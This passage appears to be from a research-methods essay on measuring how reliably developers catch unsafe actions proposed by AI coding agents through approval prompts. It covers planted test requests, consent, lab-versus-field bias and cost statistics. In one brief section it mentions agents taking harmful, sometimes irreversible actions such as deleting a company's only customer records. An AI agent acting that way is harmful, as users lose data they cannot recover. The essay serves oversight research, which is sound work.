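Following the same people for weeks can show how their approvals change as they get used to an agent. Such evidence is scarce, and *Let the Agent Do It?* found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arise during work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, so an eight-week study would cover about 160 hours per person, compared with 40 minutes in HAT-Lab.

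A user's first weeks with an agent may not be typical, because the agent is still a novelty. According to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more. A study that recorded only answers to prompts would show oversight declining, when some of it had moved to a later point. The study should also record interruptions, and could recruit established users alongside new ones.

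Researchers who measure approvers repeatedly need a new test each time, because people would recognise a planted request they had already seen. If the later tests happen to be easier, approvers will seem to improve. Giving different groups the same tests in different orders, as Ho and colleagues did with emails, separates the effect of a test's difficulty from the effect of its timing.

Participants may also leave during a study. The groups in Ho and colleagues' study varied between about 3,700 and 3,950 employees as staff came and went. In an approval study, the more worrying loss is people who keep using the agent but turn off its prompts. The catch rate among the remaining users can then change even if nobody becomes more or less careful. Researchers can address this by reporting both the share of planted requests denied when a prompt appeared and the share denied out of all those scheduled,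 counting requests scheduled for sessions without prompts as misses.

Products change before a long study ends. A six-month study of Claude Code that began in April 2026 would have started while auto mode was a preview. In the fifth month, auto mode became the default on several plans, and many participants would have stopped seeing most approval prompts. Researchers can ask participants to keep manual approval switched on, but then they are studying a setting that most people may no longer use. Holding back all updates could leave participants using software with known security flaws.

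Staggered start dates help separate the effects of experience from those of product changes. If half the participants start in April and half in June, the researcher can compare people in their second and tenth weeks using the same version on the same day. If both groups' catch rates drop after an update, the update is the likely cause, but if each group's rate drops after its own tenth week, the likely cause is experience.

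Researchers need to save records from the first day. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had none from the first eight weeks of a twelve-week study. Technical faults can also be mistaken for participants' behaviour. In two months of Ho and colleagues' study, a filter intercepted nearly all the fake emails meant for one part of the control group. Those employees would have looked cautious if the researchers had not excluded the data. Researchers studying approvals should likewise confirm that each planted request appeared on the screen before counting the answer.

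Participants' wages are a small part of the cost, because someone already pays for the work they are doing. Most of the money goes to staff who maintain the software through every update, answer questions and stay on call for months.

### Consent, bystanders and real emergencies

Neither phishing study asked employees for individual consent. Both used testing programmes that the employers already ran and that employees knew about in general terms, and the outside researchers received anonymised data. Lain and colleagues state that there was no debriefing either. A researcher who plants requests for a study can't justify skipping individual consent in the same way. Employees may also find it hard to refuse a study that their manager supports.

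The researcher can reduce this pressure by recruiting people directly, not telling the employer who refused, and reporting only group results. But group results offer little protection in a small team. At Manji's startup, only two engineers worked alongside the technical lead, so either could work out the other's score from their average.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether overseers are still alert. Overseers who miss one would take a break or be retrained. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Many airports already use test results this way openly. Under EU rules, they require screeners with low hit rates to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Participants in Ho and colleagues' study,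 in contrast, were assured that their results would not affect their employment. An approver whose job depends on catching tests has good reason to deny anything unusual, and the catch rate then no longer measures their normal behavior.

Bystanders can't consent to a study they have never heard of, but a prompt may contain a customer's name, a colleague's code or a private email. Software on the participant's computer could export only the type of command, the answer and the time taken, but less detail makes the results harder to interpret. To protect privacy, Akhawe and Felt did not record which sites users were visiting, so they could not tell which certificate warnings were false alarms. In an approval study, participants could label a sample of their own prompts as safe or unsafe without the text leaving their computer, though they might miss the same dangers again.

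A researcher may eventually see a real agent about to cause serious harm, such as deleting a company's only copy of its customer records. It would be indefensible to let an approver allow this for the sake of a clean measurement. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent. The software can record the approver's Yes and then block the action, so the miss still counts but the records survive. The researcher has to decide beforehand which actions to block, and an automatic check has to watch for them when no researcher is available.

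As with a backup, participants who know about this protection have less to lose. The consent form should therefore say, accurately, that researchers may step in but cannot promise to catch everything. Another protection is YoloFS, an experimental file system by Zhong and colleagues that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. This works for deleted files but not for a leaked password, which stays exposed even if the user rejects the changes.

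Researchers who read logs only weeks later cannot stop a harmful action, but they can still tell a participant to change a stolen password if they know whose log it is. Removing every name from the logs protects bystanders and employees but makes that warning impossible. A trusted person outside the company should therefore hold the key that links logs to people.

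## What realism costs and how to combine studies

Watching people approve an agent's actions in their own work removes several validity threats, but each decision costs far more to observe than in a laboratory. A researcher with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between many artificial decisions and a few realistic ones, or find a way to combine the two.

### A million prompts for a hundred cases

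Suppose one request in 10,000 is unsafe in ordinary work. To observe 100 natural cases, a researcher needs a million prompts, such as from 500 developers who each see 100 prompts a day for 20 working days. If the developers catch 20 of the 100, the margin of error on that 20% catch rate is still about 8 percentage points either way.

Somebody also has to find the 100 cases. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each prompt would need about 8,300 hours, which would cost €500,000 at €60 an hour. An automatic check that flagged 0.5% of prompts would cut the reading to 5,000 prompts, or about 42 hours. But the count would leave out any unsafe requests the check missed. Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands its check missed, so finding cases this way would probably make approvers look better than they are.

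Planted requests need no search. If 200 developers each see five, the researcher gets 1,000 decisions with known right answers. These contain less information than one decision each from 1,000 people, because a developer who reads carefully will tend to deny several of the five and one who never reads will deny none. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With five decisions and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so the 1,000 decisions are worth about 556 independent ones. At a catch rate of 20%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 556), or about 3.3 points.

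Planting more unsafe requests per developer soon adds little information. With 20 each, 200 developers make 4,000 decisions, but these carry only as much information as 833 independent ones, and planting more can't raise that above 1,000. Planting also makes unsafe requests more common than in normal use. A developer would see an average of 0.2 natural ones in 2,000 prompts, so adding five makes them about 26 times as common.

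The choice of requests can matter more than the number of developers. Suppose catch rates for different unsafe requests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If all 200 developers see the same five requests, the choice of those five adds a typical error of 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 points from the sample of developers. Drawing each developer's five requests from a pool of 50 reduces the error from the choice of requests to about 2.1 points, but requires writing 45 more requests and agreeing that they are unsafe.

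### When 50 field decisions beat any laboratory

A margin of error covers only chance. Adding participants to a laboratory study narrows the margin, but the new participants also have nothing to lose and also know about the study. Statisticians combine the two problems in one measure:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the true rate at work and the average result the design would give over many repetitions. Variance is the square of the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error. The square root of the mean squared error is the typical total error in percentage points.

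Suppose the true catch rate is 20% and an unbiased field study collects one independent decision from each of 50 developers. The study's standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 points. A laboratory study of unlimited size has no sampling error, so its total error equals its bias. The small field study is therefore more accurate than a laboratory study of any size if the laboratory bias exceeds about 6 points.

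| Study | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, 50 decisions | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Laboratory, 1,000 decisions | 3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Laboratory, 1,000 decisions | 10 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| Laboratory, 100,000 decisions | 10 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Field, 50 decisions, some tests recognised | 6 | 6.2 | 8.6 |

A bias of 6 points would not be unusual. The gap between laboratory and field was 18 points for the radiologists and at least 22 points, in the opposite direction, for Firefox's certificate warning. Neither gap comes from agent approvals, but researchers need a reason to assume that the gap for approvals is smaller.

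The field study is still imprecise. Its margin of error of 11 points is small enough to distinguish a catch rate of 20% from one of 60%, but too large to help a designer choose between two similar prompts.

### Four parts of the gap

*Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) splits the gap between laboratory and field into four parts: population, environment, awareness of the study, and participation (who agrees to join). List analyses treatment effects, but the same split works for a catch rate. Each of the four designs in the table removes at least one more part of the gap than the design above it. The catch rates in the table are invented.

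| Design | Approval version | Parts that remain | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Students, invented project | All four | 50% |
| Artefactual field experiment | Developers, invented project | Environment, awareness, participation | 58% |
| Framed field experiment | Developers, own projects, aware of the study | Awareness, participation | 35% |
| Natural field experiment | Developers at work, unaware of any study | None | 20% |

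In this example, replacing students with developers makes the result less accurate. The laboratory figure was 30 points too high, and the developers' figure is 38 points too high, because the students' lack of skill had offset part of the overstatement. A researcher who removes one threat can't assume that the total error has shrunk.

If approvers consent months ahead and never know which prompt is a test, the design falls between the last two. It makes them less aware of being tested but does not remove the bias that can come from who agrees to participate. Even a natural field experiment covers only the people and product it studied, as List points out, so next year's agent would still need its own evidence.

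The parts can also depend on one another. List describes professional bidders who avoided overpaying in the kind of auction they knew but overpaid in an unfamiliar laboratory version. A developer with a year's practice on one agent's prompts might similarly lose much of that advantage on an invented prompt. *Field Experiments*, an earlier paper by List, argues that for many laboratory games a realistic environment matters more than realistic participants. Participants and environment are harder to separate in studies of approvals, because project knowledge depends on matching the right person with the right files.

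### Measuring the gap with a bridging study

A bridging study runs the same test in the laboratory and in the field to measure the difference. With illustrative numbers, the steps are:

1. The researcher picks one agent, one prompt design and a pool of requests, and uses them in both settings.
2. In the laboratory, participants catch 45% of unsafe requests in 600 independent decisions. The standard error is 2.0 points.
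3. In the field, developers catch 20% in 250 independent decisions. The standard error is 2.5 points.
4. The gap is 25 points. Adding the two variances gives it a standard error of √(2.0² + 2.5²), or 3.2 points.
5. A later laboratory study of a new prompt finds a catch rate of 60%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Subtracting the gap gives an estimate of 35% for the field.
6. The researcher adds the variances again. The standard error is √(3.2² + 2.0²), or 3.8 points, for a margin of about 7.5 points.

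Even a very large laboratory study of the new prompt would leave the 3.2 points of uncertainty from the bridge. Testing the prompt directly in the field with 250 decisions would give a standard error of 3.0 points, smaller than the corrected estimate's. The bridge saves field decisions when researchers reuse it. Testing ten new prompts directly would take 2,500 field decisions, but one bridge can correct the laboratory estimates for all ten. Those estimates would share any error in the correction, though, so if it made one too high, it would make them all too high.

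Subtracting points fails at low rates, where a laboratory result of 15% would become minus 10%. The researcher could instead assume that moving to the field always multiplies the odds of a catch by the same factor, here about 0.31. The 15% then becomes 5%, and the 60% becomes 31% instead of 35%. One bridge can't show which method is right. The researcher also needs a separate correction for the false denial rate, which may move differently.

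The larger assumption is that the gap stays the same for other prompts and agents. To test this across prompts, researchers can measure the gap for two prompts and compare. Suppose the catch rate falls from 45% to 20% with one prompt and from 60% to 45% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference between the gaps, a study needs about 700 independent decisions in each of four groups. If each developer sees five planted requests and the correlation between a developer's decisions is 0.2, the two field groups alone need more than 500 developers.

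Researchers who can't do this can treat variation between bridges as another source of error. If bridges for three agents found gaps of 15, 25 and 35 points, the standard deviation of the gaps would be 10 points. A corrected laboratory result for a fourth agent would then have a standard error of at least 10 points, and observing 50 decisions in the field would give a more accurate estimate. Such variation would not be surprising. List cites an analysis of 86 meta-scientific studies in which allowing for differences in population, design and analysis roughly doubled the standard errors.

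The best-known example of something like a bridging study is List's work with sports card dealers, described in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007). List invited dealers into a laboratory, where they gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. He then sent undercover buyers to the same group of dealers at a card show. When a buyer could not have the card graded or was unlikely to return, paying more had little effect on quality. Dealers at the show who had refused the laboratory invitation seemed to reward generous buyers even less, though the difference was not statistically significant. A laboratory study of approvals could likewise miss the least careful people because they decline to take part, but unlike List, a researcher can't test them by planting requests without their consent.

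Using the same people in both settings prevents population differences from contributing to the gap in results. This works best when the field test comes first, before a debriefing reveals the planted requests. Mathis, Vaniea and Khamis (2021), in *Prototyping Usable Privacy and Security Systems*, note that deception prevents researchers from reusing participants at all. A company with 600 developers could then supply only three studies of 200 people. The 12 security researchers they interviewed also raised the high cost of field studies, especially for hardware.

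None of the five agent studies from 2026 ran its test in both settings. Al-Ubaydli and List saw a similar lack of evidence in economics. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, they concluded that economists need more field experiments linking the laboratory to natural settings before they can say much about how well results carry over.

### Does the better prompt stay better?

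A product designer may only need to know which of two prompts is better. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory experiments can be expected to show only the direction of an effect, not its size. The direction carries over as long as no difference between the laboratory and the field reverses it, which is a much weaker requirement than the effect staying the same size.

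In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding details and a log to the short prompt raised volunteers' catch rate from 45% to 67.5%. If developers read only 30% of prompts and approved the rest, the rates would fall to 13.5% and about 20%. The longer prompt's advantage would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to less than 7.

The ranking could also reverse in practice, because developers could switch the prompts off and the laboratory participants could not. At the volunteers' median speeds, 100 prompts a day would take 65 minutes with the log and 27 minutes without it. Suppose half of developers switched off the prompts with the log and a fifth switched off the prompts without it. If the rest were as careful as the volunteers, the prompts with the log would stop 34% of all unsafe requests and those without it would stop 36%, so relying on the laboratory results would have meant choosing the wrong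 design.

Kessler and Vesterlund describe the same kind of reversal in charity auctions. All-pay auctions, where losing bidders also pay, raised more than other methods in the laboratory but less in the field, because donors could stay out. Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody buys, earned less than sealed bids in the laboratory but more in the field. A later laboratory experiment produced both results by changing how fast the price fell. Researchers studying approvals could likewise let participants switch prompts off, or vary how often prompts appear, to see whether the ranking stays the same.

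Evidence from psychology suggests that reversals between the laboratory and the field are uncommon but frequent enough to matter. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, found considerable agreement between effect sizes in the two settings. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, extended the comparison to 217 pairs of results from 82 meta-analyses. Results from workplace research carried over most reliably, while those from social psychology most often changed direction. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field* reports that 30 of the 217 pairs (14%) pointed in opposite directions.

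The British Psychological Society's account of the same research notes that small effects can reverse more easily than large ones. By that standard, the 31-point gain from Hossain and colleagues' weakest prompt to their strongest is a much safer guide than the eight points from rearranging the same facts. Approving an agent's actions is often a workplace task, which is mildly encouraging, but it also involves wanting to look responsible, a motive closer to social psychology.

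### What artificial experiments are for

Levitt and List object to treating laboratory numbers as estimates of behaviour elsewhere, though they don't dispute that the direction of an effect often carries over. In their model, people care about money and about doing the right thing, and being watched gives the second motive more weight. They list five influences that can differ outside the laboratory: moral concerns, scrutiny, context, who takes part, and stakes. In one experiment they cite, 46% of people gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the researcher could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List add that later data cast doubt on this result.

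For approvals, this objection applies more to the threshold than to discriminability, because being watched can't teach participants what an unfamiliar shell command does. Levitt and List also mention that laboratory participants can't ask a friend or an expert for help. A developer can ask a colleague about a strange command, so in this respect a laboratory study may underestimate how well people perform.

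The economist Colin Camerer replied, in Kessler and Vesterlund's account, that researchers can change nearly every feature of a laboratory to match a particular setting, except that they are openly observing people. He saw no evidence that such experiments fail to generalise. A researcher studying approvals can provide a real coding agent, a four-hour session and money to lose. But open observation is one of the main threats here, and a briefing can't replace a year's work on a project. The lack of evidence is also only mildly reassuring for approvals until somebody compares results from the laboratory with results from the field.

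Camerer also argued that experiments need external validity when they inform policy, but not when they test general principles. Anthropic used its tester study to support changing a product's default, so by this standard the study needed external validity. A study of whether people pay less attention to repeated prompts might not. Kessler and Vesterlund argue that tests of general principles need it too, because a principle that held only in the laboratory would not be general.

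The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on other grounds in 1983. He argued that researchers may be testing what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or showing what can happen, even if it rarely does, and that they often don't intend to predict everyday behaviour. For example, a vendor might claim that people always deny a harmful action once the prompt states its consequence. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests with such a prompt, which would refute the claim however unlike real approvers they were.

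Mook adds that artificiality can even strengthen a conclusion. Those volunteers judged only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so neither long hours nor rare threats can explain their misses. Mook's defence doesn't justify using the 24% as an estimate for developers at work.

### What METR paid for real work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice tested whether AI tools make developers faster by paying them to work on their own open-source projects (METR, 2026). Developers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. An approval study on real projects would face the same problems as these studies.

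The first trial, in early 2025, had 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to a summary by the blogger Philipp Dubach. It paid the developers $150 an hour. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. Developers could be just as wrong when they say they read every prompt carefully.

METR's second trial began in August 2025, paid $50 an hour, and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Assuming for illustration that the average task took two hours, wages came to about $74,000 in the first trial and at least $80,000 in the second, which covered more than three times as many tasks.

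But some participants now avoided working without AI. Some developers declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The ten returning developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI (from 38% faster to 9% slower) and the 47 new ones 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the missing people and tasks are those AI helps most. It attributes their absence more to rising expectations of AI than to the lower pay.

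A trial that assigned tasks to manual approval or an automatic check could lose people in the same way. Suppose 50 developers catch 35% of unsafe requests and another 50 catch 5%, for an average of 20%. If 30 developers in the second group refuse to go back to answering prompts, the remaining 70 catch 26% on average. That bias of 6 points is larger than the chance error of a field study with 50 decisions. Developers might also withhold long tasks that would trigger many prompts, the tasks most likely to wear out their attention.

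METR's developers also had trouble recording their time when they ran several agents at once. In an approval study, a person who takes four minutes to answer a prompt may have spent all of that time thinking about it, or none of it.

METR's proposed remedies would bring back other threats in an approval study. Short, intensive sessions with higher pay would discourage avoidance but leave developers little time to habituate. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop developers from choosing convenient tasks but would also prevent them from drawing on their knowledge of the project. Assigning each developer to one condition for all their work would lead them to withhold fewer tasks, but the study would need more developers, and more might refuse to join.

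### Matching designs to threats

A researcher can use the table to start from the threat that would do most damage to a particular claim.

| Design | Threats it reduces | Threats it leaves or creates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short laboratory study with a flat fee | Doubt about which requests were unsafe | Low stakes, awareness, frequent unsafe requests, unfamiliar project | A few euros per participant |
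| Laboratory study with money to lose | Low stakes, in part | Rules about losses can reveal what to look for | The money participants keep |
| Laboratory study with demand bounds | Uncertainty about participants pleasing the researcher | Extra attention from being watched | Two or three times as many participants |
| Laboratory sessions over several days | Too little time for habituation | Dropout, boredom with the study, usually frequent unsafe requests | Repeated payments |
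| Developers on copies of their own projects | Lack of skill and project knowledge | Low stakes, awareness, avoidance of unwelcome conditions | Professional wages and preparing each project |
| Usage logs | Awareness, low stakes, short sessions, artificial base rate | No known right answers, actions that never reach a prompt | Access to the vendor's data, and labelling |
| Incident reports | Test cases unlike real accidents | No count of catches, unnoticed harm missing | Weeks of reading |
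| Planted requests in live work | Low stakes, unfamiliar project, much of the awareness | Recognised tests, raised base rate, refusals, colleagues who warn each other | Special software and staff on call |
| Long deployment | Short sessions, novelty of the agent | Dropout, product updates | Months of staff time |
| Bridging study | Unknown size and direction of the laboratory bias | A gap that may differ for the next prompt or agent | A field study and a matching laboratory study |
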